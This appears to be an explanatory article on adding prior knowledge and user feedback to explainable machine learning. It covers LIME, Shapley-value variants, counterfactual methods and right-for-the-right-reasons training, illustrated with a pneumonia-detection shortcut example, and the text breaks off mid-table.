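# User feedback and fixed prior knowledge in explainable machine learning

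## Explanations, domain knowledge and the points where they meet

Explainable machine learning is the study of methods that give people a readable account of why a model produced its output. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called weights, to example data. Large models have millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about a given decision by reading them. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, or explainers, which account for a prediction in a short form, such as a list of scores or a rule. Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a trained model without changing it.

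People who read explanations usually know things that the model's data do not contain. A radiologist, for example, knows that pneumonia shows in the lungs, not in the corner of the film. Such domain knowledge can enter a system as a prior, which someone formalizes before users see any explanation, or as feedback, where users correct an explanation and the system changes in response. Priors and feedback can each act on the explainer alone or on the model it describes.

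### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

Their method, LIME, gets its scores from a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, copies with some words missing), runs the original model on each, gives more weight to copies closer to the original case, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results. Formally, it chooses the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the original model f within the neighbourhood π, and Ω measures how complex g is. Ribeiro and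 colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Shapley values are attributions from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average prediction, reveal the features one at a time, and record how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, each score is w(x − E[x]), the feature's weight times the difference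 between its value and its average. If a house-price model adds £2,000 per square metre and a flat is 10 square metres larger than average, its size gets a score of £20,000.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. One can give such an explanation without knowing what causes what in the world, since it only describes how the output depends on the inputs. Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because there are some variables a person cannot change.

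Rules state conditions under which the model gives a certain output. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lender's model that approves a request if the salary is above 50,000 and the applicant is older than 24. A rule can summarise a whole model or cover one case. LORE, the method from *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), produces a rule for one case by fitting a small decision tree to artificial neighbours of that case and reading the rule off the tree.

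Some explanations use concepts, properties that people have names for, in place of raw inputs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a way to test whether an image network represents a concept such as "striped". An analyst collects photos of striped objects and random photos, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the network's internal activations (the numbers that its middle layers compute). The direction that separates the two sets represents the concept. The units an explanation uses limit what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", no list of important image patches will show that it relies on the sepia tone.

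### A pneumonia model with a shortcut

Suppose a hospital group trains a model to score chest X-rays for pneumonia from two yes-or-no features. The first, x1, is 1 if the lungs show an opacity, a pale patch where air should look dark. The second, x2, is 1 if the X-ray carries one particular hospital's tag. In the training data the two features always agree, because all the pneumonia cases came from the hospital with the tag and all the healthy patients came from elsewhere. The model learns the score 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and flags pneumonia when the score exceeds 0.5.

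Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit these data equally well. Because the two columns are identical, training that starts both weights at zero keeps them equal. The model classifies every training patient correctly. But at a hospital that does not use the tag, no score can exceed 0.5, so the model misses every case. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task.

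The example simplifies a real finding. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

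To test whether the difference in prevalence was to blame, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the prevalence of pneumonia at each of the two sources. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on familiar hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used hospital identity as a stand-in for disease. Similarly, models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Real shortcuts are harder to isolate than x2, though. Most regions of the NIH images were enough on their own to identify the source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

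### What the data leave to the user

If a patient has both the opacity and the tag, and half of the training patients had pneumonia, the linear formula gives each feature 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Adding both values to the average score of 0.5 gives the patient's score of 1. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not distinguish the opacity, which is a sign of disease, from the tag, which comes from hospital administration.

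*Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey by Beckh, Müller and colleagues, describes this as a general limit of explainers that work from data alone. Attribution methods can detect that a feature correlates with the output but can't explain why it is relevant, so users have to put the scores in context using their own knowledge. A layperson may lack that knowledge, and some inputs, such as raw audio signals, are hard for anyone to interpret. The right context also depends on the reader. An explanation from a clinical support system, for example, has to make sense to the clinician first, not the patient.

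Identifying a shortcut requires knowledge from outside the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut as a model's use of such a correlation. Its main example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background of the photo. If the task were to sort the same photos by where the birds live, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's body the spurious one.

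Better explainers would not show whether a model shares the inner structure of the phenomenon it predicts. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that are equally reliable and have equally accurate explanations, although only one shares that structure. Reliability and explanation accuracy together cannot distinguish the two models. Scientists can force a model to share a known structure, but then the structure in the explanation comes from their assumption. A prior can therefore supply information missing from the data, but an explanation that repeats the prior is not evidence that the prior is true.

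In *ReasonX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) define background knowledge as anything relevant to the decision that does not emerge from the data. Examples range from a law of nature to one borrower's minimum loan amount.

### Three routes and four cells

Beckh and colleagues identify three ways that knowledge enters explainable machine learning systems. First, it can be built into the training pipeline. In one of their examples, biologists' knowledge of genes determines which neurons a network has and how they connect, so each neuron has a meaning from the start. Second, it can go into the explainer, either as a formal prior that developers integrate once or through an interface where users respond to explanations. Third, people can learn something from an explanation and put it back into the pipeline. The survey's example is an image model that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark,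 a flaw that explanations revealed.

The same work falls into four finer categories, depending on whether the knowledge comes from a fixed prior or from user feedback, and whether it changes the explainer or the model.

Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, use a fixed prior to change the explainer but not the model that predicts the risk. Their example is a hypothetical patient at risk of diabetes. An ordinary counterfactual might call for 0.5 g/L less blood sugar and 50 g more carbohydrate, which means little to this patient. Given a list of features the patient is familiar with, the explainer searches for a counterfactual that uses them and finds one with 30 more minutes of running and a weight loss of 2 kg.

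A fixed prior can also change the model. Beckh and colleagues describe a case from skin cancer screening in which some images, all from one class, show colourful patches next to the lesion. Rieger and colleagues used annotations of these patches to train the network so that the patches would not influence its output. The method belongs to the same family as the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, which penalises a model during training for using features that experts have ruled out.

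In ReasonX, user feedback acts on the explainer. In an example from State and colleagues, a decision tree puts a case in class 0 if its two numbers add up to less than 5, and the case being explained has the values 2 and 2. A user who asks what would lead to class 1 can add the constraint that the first number cannot change, which means the second must be at least 3. Users can withdraw such a constraint as easily as they add it, and the tree never changes.

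Learning in which user feedback changes the model is usually called explanatory interactive learning. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) describes it as a loop in which people correct the explanation as well as the label. In the best-known example, a model classifies a husky as a wolf because of the snow behind it, the user marks the snow as irrelevant, and the system retrains on that correction. CAIPI was the first such system.

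For the pneumonia model, the four cells look like this:

| | The explainer changes | The model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | Developers bar administrative features from all explanations. Users see only the opacity, and the score still depends on the tag. | Developers penalise any weight on the tag during training. The weights become 1 and 0. |
| User feedback | A radiologist sees the tag and asks for an explanation in clinical terms. The score still depends on the tag. | A radiologist marks the tag as irrelevant, and the system retrains. The weights move towards 1 and 0. |

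The grid does not match the three routes exactly. Beckh and colleagues place expert annotations of irrelevant regions on the third route, knowledge derived from explanations. But experts can draw these annotations before anyone has seen an explanation, in which case the annotations are a fixed prior. Teso and colleagues note that several techniques now used interactively began with such fixed annotations, and that it was often unclear where the annotations would come from, since most datasets have none.

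### Plausibility and faithfulness

In the left-hand column of the table, the explanation seems better to the user, but the model stays as bad as it was. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

An explanation that attributes the pneumonia score entirely to the opacity is plausible to the radiologist but unfaithful, because removing the tag lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 and the flag disappears. An explanation that gives the opacity and the tag equal credit is faithful, and it is useful because it will strike the radiologist as absurd. The statement "Without the opacity, the model would not have flagged this patient" is an intermediate case. It is both plausible and true, but the same statement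 about the tag is also true, and a prior that admits only clinical features will always select the one about the opacity. Beckh and colleagues warn against this, writing that added knowledge should not serve to make a model merely appear more plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge relies on it in a case about reoffending. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Measuring whether users perform better does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it without knowing anything about how the model works. The worry has grown with large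 language models, which can write explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than its definition suggests because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary across tasks and models. One common proxy treats the explanation as a small model and measures how often it makes the same decision as the original. On the training patients, the rule "flag if there is an opacity" always agrees with the pneumonia model, so this proxy would rate it perfectly faithful. The rule fails only on patients with an opacity and no tag, and the training data contain none. *Navigating Disagreement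 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness can only be assessed against a definite claim about the model. Here, the rule is faithful as a claim about the model's decisions on familiar patients, but not as a claim about its decisions once the tag is gone. The rule's plausibility is not evidence for either claim. Experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) likewise found that faithfulness cannot be inferred from plausibility or from resistance to shortcuts.

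### Understanding and control

Teso and colleagues use two further terms for what explanations can do for a user. Understanding means that explanations help users form a better picture of the model's overall logic, including its flaws. A working sense of what the model does is often enough, without knowledge of its internals. Control means that users who have found a flaw can change the model to correct it. EluciDebug, an email sorter, offers both by showing users which words it relies on and letting them adjust the importance of those words.

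Understanding a model and having control over it can occur separately. Someone who reads a post-hoc explanation may gain understanding but remains what Teso and colleagues call a passive observer. In active learning, where a model asks people to label the examples it is unsure about, annotators shape the model without seeing its logic. When training uses a fixed prior, whoever wrote the prior has control, and the eventual users may never hear of it. Feedback that changes the model is meant to combine understanding with control, but that control depends on a faithful explanation. If a model relies on a tag in an image but the explanation shows only the opacity, a radiologist can't see the error to correct it, and the model continues to rely on the tag.

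## Priors built into the explanation method

A prediction usually has many true explanations, and an explainer has to select one. Most explainers use a technical criterion, such as choosing the closest counterfactual or the surrogate that best fits the model near the case. A prior adds another criterion, for example that the explanation should use features the reader knows. It does not change the model or correct its errors.

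### A cost for unfamiliar explanations

Jeyasothy and colleagues put such priors into a general form. Among all candidate explanations e for a case x, the explainer picks the one that minimises

agg( penalty(e), incompatibility(e, E) )

The penalty measures how poor the explanation e is by ordinary standards, such as its distance from x if e is a counterfactual. The incompatibility measures how badly e fits the prior knowledge E, which here is a set of features. The function agg combines the two numbers. If agg is a weighted sum, a low penalty can make up for a high incompatibility, but if it takes the larger of the two, both have to be low for the result to be low.

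An explanation can suit a user's knowledge by keeping to familiar terms or by adding what the user does not know. For a surrogate such as LIME's linear model, Jeyasothy and colleagues measure incompatibility by counting features. Counting those outside E, the set of features the user knows, keeps the explanation in familiar terms, while counting those inside E favours new information. A radiologist's E would contain the opacity but not the hospital tag, so the first count can steer an explanation away from the hospital-tag shortcut and the second can steer it towards that shortcut.

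Their method for counterfactuals, KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation), keeps to familiar terms. Its cost is

‖x − e‖² + λ · (sum of squared changes in features outside E)

With λ = 0 this gives the ordinary nearest counterfactual. A very large λ rules out any change outside E.

Take a patient with neither opacity nor tag, at (0, 0), and treat both features as continuous, so that 0.5 means a faint opacity or a half-visible tag. The pneumonia model's boundary is the line on which the two features add up to 1. With E = {opacity}, the cheapest point on that line is

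( (1 + λ)/(2 + λ), 1/(2 + λ) )

At λ = 0 the result is (0.5, 0.5), which reflects the model's equal weights. At λ = 8 it is (0.9, 0.1). Both are accurate, because the model flags the patient just beyond either point. But someone who sees only (0.9, 0.1) will probably conclude that the model depends almost entirely on the opacity, although the tag still has half the weight. If the extra penalty applied to the opacity instead, the result would be (0.1, 0.9), and the model's use of the tag would be easy to notice.

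To find a counterfactual, KICE draws random points from a small ellipse around the case and checks whether the model puts any of them in the other class. If not, it draws from larger and larger elliptical shells until it finds a point that the model does. All points on the edge of an ellipse have equal cost, so each ellipse is √(1 + λ) times longer along features in E than along other features. At λ = 8, the search reaches three times as far along the opacity as along the tag.

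Jeyasothy and colleagues compared KICE with the nearest counterfactual and with a strict version that changes only features in E. The table gives the average squared distance from the original case, with the part due to features outside E in brackets.

| | Half-moons (artificial data) | Boston house prices | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0.32 (0.14) | 1.48 (0.70) | 8.82 (7.27) |
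| KICE | 0.42 (0.08) | 1.72 (0.13) | 10.74 (1.25) |
| Changes in E only | 1.48 (0) | 2.26 (0) | 22.42 (0) |

On the breast cancer data, KICE cut unfamiliar changes by 83% and increased the total squared distance by 22%. The strict version found no counterfactual for 20% of the half-moons cases and 11% of the breast cancer cases, and the averages exclude these cases. So a soft preference has a practical advantage over a ban. The experiments don't show whether it helps readers, because they involved no users and E came from the features in a shallow decision tree rather than anyone's actual knowledge.

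### Changes a person could make

Other priors concern which actions are possible. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, study recourse, a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things within their control. For a person x rejected by a linear classifier, they look for the easiest action a such that x + a is approved and a belongs to A(x), the set of actions open to them. A(x) excludes changes to age and allows some features to change in only one direction, since people can gain a PhD but not lose one. In the general framework above, the incompatibility is zero for actions in A(x) and arbitrarily large for all others.

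Their solver finds the lowest-cost permitted action or proves that none exists, which can reveal something about the model. In one experiment, they trained credit models on 30,000 people, varying the strength of a penalty that pushes weights to zero. Stronger penalties hardly changed test error, but they left some people with no recourse and raised the median cost for the rest from 0.20 to 0.39. The typical person then had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles instead of 20. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A feature for recent defaults would have avoided the problem. In another experiment, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median cost for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66.

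An actionable counterfactual is a poor guide to why a model refused someone. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that such actions do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction. If a lender's model weights age heavily, an applicant will read about debts and savings but never about age, which they cannot change. That is reasonable for an applicant who wants a loan, but it would mislead an auditor looking for age discrimination.

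Listing which features can change is not enough when features affect each other. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the example of a counterfactual that adds a Master's degree without changing the person's age. The result looks likely given the data because many people of that age have a Master's, but this person can't earn one without getting older.

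A counterfactual method can replace the usual distance with one based on a structural causal model, a set of functions that compute each feature from its causes. Features without known causes should stay close to their original values. A feature with known causes should be close to the value that its function predicts from the *new* values of those causes. For example, if savings are normally a fifth of income, a counterfactual that raises income from £30,000 to £45,000 should also raise savings from £6,000 to £9,000. Leaving savings at £6,000 adds £3,000 to the distance, even though savings have not changed. If the functions are unknown, simpler penalties can stand in for them. A penalty for falling age, for instance, is zero if age rises and otherwise equals the size of the fall.

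Mahajan and colleagues tested this on census data, selecting people so that high income went with low age. CEM, a method that keeps counterfactuals close to the data distribution, satisfied the age and education constraints only about 40% of the time. It also scored about 40% on data about grape quality and zero on a small simulated dataset. The causal methods did better on all three, as expected, since the score measures the constraints they were built to respect. CEM's failure is the more useful result because it shows that keeping counterfactuals close to the data distribution does not ensure that they satisfy these constraints. Mahajan and colleagues also describe a variant that learns feasibility from users' yes-or-no labels.

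### Causal knowledge in Shapley values

Priors on counterfactuals affect which true statement the user sees. Priors on attributions can change what the scores mean.

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the features can be revealed, and they satisfy a symmetry rule that gives equal credit to features carrying identical information. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops this rule and averages only over orders that fit known causal relations, usually with causes before effects. The method doesn't need a complete causal graph, since knowing that age comes before education is enough to exclude some orders. When only some features have been revealed, the method averages the model's predictions over realistic cases that share those features, which avoids impossible combinations such as a husband who has never married.

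One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a neural network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses.

A different order can test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions in which women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the fair set, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the unfair set, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were above zero in both sets, so they did not reveal the difference. When the prior required department to be revealed before gender, the value for gender fell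 to zero in the fair set and stayed above zero in the unfair set.

Choosing the order of features can also hide a shortcut. For a pneumonia patient with both the opacity and the tag, the model's score is 0.5 above average. The two features always agree in the training data, so once one is known, the other adds nothing. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the full 0.5, and the other gets 0. If the developers put clinical features first, the tag gets no credit. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would negate the benefits of their method, and ask that a domain expert verify it.

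Asymmetric Shapley values are also sensitive to causal links that have no effect. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 1/4. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength from one input to the other changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2.

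Heskes and colleagues keep all the feature orders but change how the explainer treats unknown features. The explainer computes what the average prediction would be if someone actively set the known features to their values and any effects on other features followed. This separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, adding 10 rentals for each degree above average. Today is 4 degrees above average, and the season by itself would account for 2 of them. The methods divide the 40 extra rentals as follows:

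| | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values (features treated as independent) | 0 | 40 |
| Causal Shapley values | 10 | 30 |
| Asymmetric causal values, season first | 20 | 20 |

Season gets credit in the last two rows although the model never uses it. Heskes and colleagues defend this, arguing that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. A temperature of 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, but ordinary Shapley values give the same explanation for a 13 °C day in either season. They also describe the opposing view of Janzing and colleagues, who hold that ordinary Shapley values are correct if the aim is to explain the algorithm, because its inputs should then be kept separate from the real-world features they describe. The two sides are answering different questions. Someone who wants to know why rentals are high today may well want to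 hear about the season, whereas someone checking the model for shortcuts needs to know which inputs it uses.

For the pneumonia model, causal values depend on the graph. If neither feature causes the other, each gets 0.25, the same as without a prior. If the graph wrongly contains an arrow from the opacity to the tag, the opacity gets 0.375 and the tag 0.125.

Such methods have become easier to use. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user supplies a partial causal order and, for causal values, states which groups of features are confounded, meaning they share a hidden cause. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) describes a way to use a single causal model to estimate all the causal effects needed.

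*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further in letting causal relations override the model. The method infers a causal graph from the data, estimates each feature's total causal effect on the target, multiplies the feature's attribution by its share of those effects, and rescales the scores to the usual Shapley total. By one of the paper's theorems, a feature with no causal path to the target gets a score of zero. The paper presents this as an advantage because it removes credit from features that merely correlate with the outcome, but shortcuts are such features too. If the graph has no path from the tag to pneumonia, the tag gets 0 and the opacity gets the full 0.5, whatever weights the model uses.

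### Realistic neighbours

Explainers such as LIME and LORE test a model on artificial neighbours of a case, but random changes can produce neighbours that make no sense. *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025) added domain knowledge to neighbour generation in LORE, which takes its rules from a small decision tree.

They tried this on two random forests (models that combine many decision trees). One classified the movements of fishing vessels. A hard constraint kept each vessel's speed statistics in order, with the minimum no higher than the lower quartile, the lower quartile no higher than the median, and so on. A soft constraint made the generator more likely to change features that distinguish the predicted type of movement. The other model predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces from the preceding weeks. For this model,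 the generator used the probability of moving from one level to another between weeks, which made jumps from the lowest level to the highest rare.

For the vessels, the average distance between a case and its neighbours fell from 119 with random generation to 2.2 with the constraints, and the neighbours' distribution became much closer to the training data's. In the COVID-19 study, however, the random neighbours were closer to the training data than the constrained ones. The decision trees shrank in both studies. In the examples given, the vessel tree went from 153 leaves to 3, and the COVID-19 tree from 136 to 2.

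Cappuccio and colleagues expected better neighbours to yield better explanations, but they report that this did not happen. One rule predicted a COVID-19 level because the levels two and six weeks earlier did not have particular values, and an epidemiologist is unlikely to reason that way. They conclude that domain knowledge in the neighbours is a "necessary but insufficient condition" for explanations that match human thinking, and they attribute much of the problem to rule extraction that looks for the fewest conditions separating the classes. The small trees are not clear evidence of success either, because a tree can be small simply because its neighbours barely differ, and tree size does not measure how often the tree agrees with the model.

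Realism can also make shortcuts harder to detect. To separate the opacity from the tag, an explainer has to try an example of a patient who has only one of them. A radiologist would accept such an example, because opacities occur in every hospital, but a generator that copies the training data would not produce it, because the data contain no such patient. Cappuccio and colleagues estimated their transition probabilities from training data and chose which vessel features to change using decision trees fitted to the same data. Such constraints may carry over the correlations that an explanation should expose.

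### Weighing a prior against evidence from the model

LIME's random sampling has another drawback, which is that two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, show three noticeably different explanations of one photo of a Bernese mountain dog, each from 100 samples, about as many as their setup could process in 20 seconds. Their remedy is to combine LIME's estimate with a prior estimate. In the simplest case, with one feature, the score is

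(λ·μ₀ + αwn·β) / (λ + αwn)

Here β is the estimate from n new samples and μ₀ is the prior value. The weight of the new evidence depends on n, the samples' precision α and their closeness weight w. The prior's weight λ (unrelated to the λ in KICE) acts like a number of samples collected in advance.

For the tag in the pneumonia model, the correct estimate is 0.5. If that estimate has weight 1 and developers add a prior of 0 with weight 3, the score becomes (3 × 0 + 1 × 0.5)/4 = 0.125, a quarter of the tag's real influence. More sampling reduces the error by giving the estimate more weight. If the estimate had weight 27, the score would be 0.45.

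Zhao and colleagues measured consistency with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement between repeated runs on how to rank the features) to 1 (complete agreement). Across 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, LIME's consistency was very low with fewer than about 200 samples. Informative priors raised consistency and made the explanations less sensitive to how LIME defines a case's neighbourhood. A version without prior knowledge did no better than LIME. Consistency alone is weak evidence of quality, because an explainer that always returned its prior, regardless of the model, would also score 1.

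The tests of BayLIME's faithfulness are therefore more important. In one, the prior came from Grad-CAM, an explainer that uses a network's internal gradients. The researchers removed the highest-scoring parts of each image and measured how quickly the network's confidence dropped, then did the reverse, adding parts back. With roughly 100 to 400 samples, BayLIME did better than LIME, the Shapley-based explainer SHAP, and Grad-CAM alone.

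In the other test, the networks contained backdoors, small patches planted during an attack that make a network misclassify any image containing them. The true cause of the error is therefore known. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that estimates where the patch is. The table shows how much each method's highlighted area overlapped with the real patch, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Overlap in the BadNet attack | Overlap in the TrojanAttack attack |
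|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0 | 0.15 |
| LIME alone | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME, combining the two | 0.406 | 0.637 |

A prior can help an explainer find a backdoor. The gains over LIME are small, but they matter because a backdoor is a shortcut that someone planted on purpose.

Whether a prior improves an estimate depends on how wrong the prior is and how noisy the estimate is. If the prior has three quarters of the total weight, as above, and the true value is 0.5, a prior of 0 lowers the average squared error only when the sampling noise has a standard deviation above about 0.39. A prior of 0.4 lowers it when the standard deviation is above about 0.08.

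### When an explanation repeats its prior

Developers can check an explainer by changing the model and seeing whether the explanation changes. Suppose they repair the pneumonia model so that its weights become 1 for the opacity and 0 for the tag. The table shows what each method attributes to the tag before and after the repair. For KICE, the figure is the change in the tag that the counterfactual requires.

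| Method and prior | Model with shortcut | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values, no prior | 0.25 | 0 |
| BayLIME, prior of 0 with weight 3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| KICE, λ = 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, opacity first | 0 | 0 |
| Causal SHAP, no path from tag to disease | 0 | 0 |

BayLIME and KICE explanations still change after the repair, though a busy radiologist might dismiss 0.1 as negligible. The last two methods give the same explanation for both models, so they can't show whether the shortcut is there.

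Zhao and colleagues warn that BayLIME might produce "consistently and robustly bad" explanations if it is given a bad prior. They define a good prior as one that accurately reflects the model's behaviour, and call it "cheating" to choose a prior because the resulting explanation looks good to users. They also argue that nobody can be certain a prior is good, and that it would be unwise to discard evidence without a sound reason.

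That argument works for their own priors because these came from other explainers, a backdoor detector and explanations of similar cases, which are all evidence about the model. The knowledge that hospital tags do not cause pneumonia is only evidence about the disease. Using it as a prior on the model's weights assumes that the model has learned this fact too, which is what the radiologist wants to find out.

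The problem also affects explanations that are images. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes activation maximisation, which searches for the input that a network associates most strongly with a class. Without a prior, the search tends to produce meaningless mosaics. Blurring the image at each step, or requiring it to be as smooth as a natural photo, gives recognisable pictures. The smoothness then comes from the prior, so it is not evidence that the network responds to smooth, natural shapes.

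Developers can guard against this by showing the explanation with and without the prior. For the patient at (0, 0), a radiologist who sees both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) can tell that the emphasis on the opacity comes from the prior and that the model still uses the tag.

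## Priors built into the model's training

To remove a shortcut, a prior has to affect the model's training. Beckh and colleagues list four places where a prior can enter: the training data, the choice of architecture (some architectures have named concepts built in), the learning algorithm, and the finished model, which developers can check against existing knowledge. Most priors about explanations enter through the learning algorithm, as an extra term in the loss, the number that training minimizes. This term grows when the model's explanation conflicts with what experts know.

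### Right for the right reasons

The approach goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their loss has three terms, each summed over the training data or the weights:

−Σ y·log ŷ + λ₁·Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂·Σ θ²

The first term, "right answers", is the usual classification loss. y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the model gives to each class, so the term is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The second term, "right reasons", uses an annotation A, which is 1 where an expert has marked a feature as irrelevant to an example and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if the feature changed slightly. The term therefore penalises sensitivity only to the marked features. The third term is weight decay,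 which keeps all the weights θ small.

The pneumonia model is linear, so the gradient of its score for each feature is just that feature's weight. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data, so we can hold w₁ + w₂ = 1 fixed in place of the first term. With weight decay of strength 1 and a penalty of strength 8 on the tag, training minimises

w₁² + w₂² + 8·w₂²

Without the last term, the minimum is at (0.5, 0.5). Including it and substituting w₁ = 1 − w₂ gives (1 − w₂)² + 9w₂², which is smallest at w₂ = 0.1, so the weights move to (0.9, 0.1). A patient with an opacity but no tag now scores 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the model flags them. KICE also produced (0.9, 0.1) at λ = 8, but as a counterfactual, and the model still missed this patient.

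The training patients' scores do not change, because each patient has either both features or neither. Accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals therefore can't show whether the penalty is strong enough. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

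The method shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when a case is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. It uses a penalty instead of deleting the marked features because the annotations may be imprecise.

Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% in testing on digits without squares. When the researchers penalised the network for relying on the squares, test accuracy rose to that level. The test is easy, though, because the squares sit in the corners, away from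 the digit, so the annotation never covers real evidence.

If nobody can say which features are irrelevant, the same loss can be used to train alternative models for an expert to choose from. Ross and colleagues trained a model, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a second model, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on images without the squares.

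### Measuring importance differently

Later methods keep the structure of the loss but replace input gradients with other measures of importance. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, use contextual decomposition, which splits the signal in each layer of a network into the part that comes from a chosen group of features and the rest. At the last layer, the first part is the group's contribution to the output. Their method, CDEP, penalises the difference between this contribution and a target, which is zero for irrelevant features. Because the calculation runs forwards through the network along with the prediction, training does not need the gradient of a gradient, which is slow to compute and takes a lot of memory.

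The skin cancer images were a realistic test of CDEP. About half of the benign images had a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. The table shows performance on test images without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that were correct.

| Training method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 |
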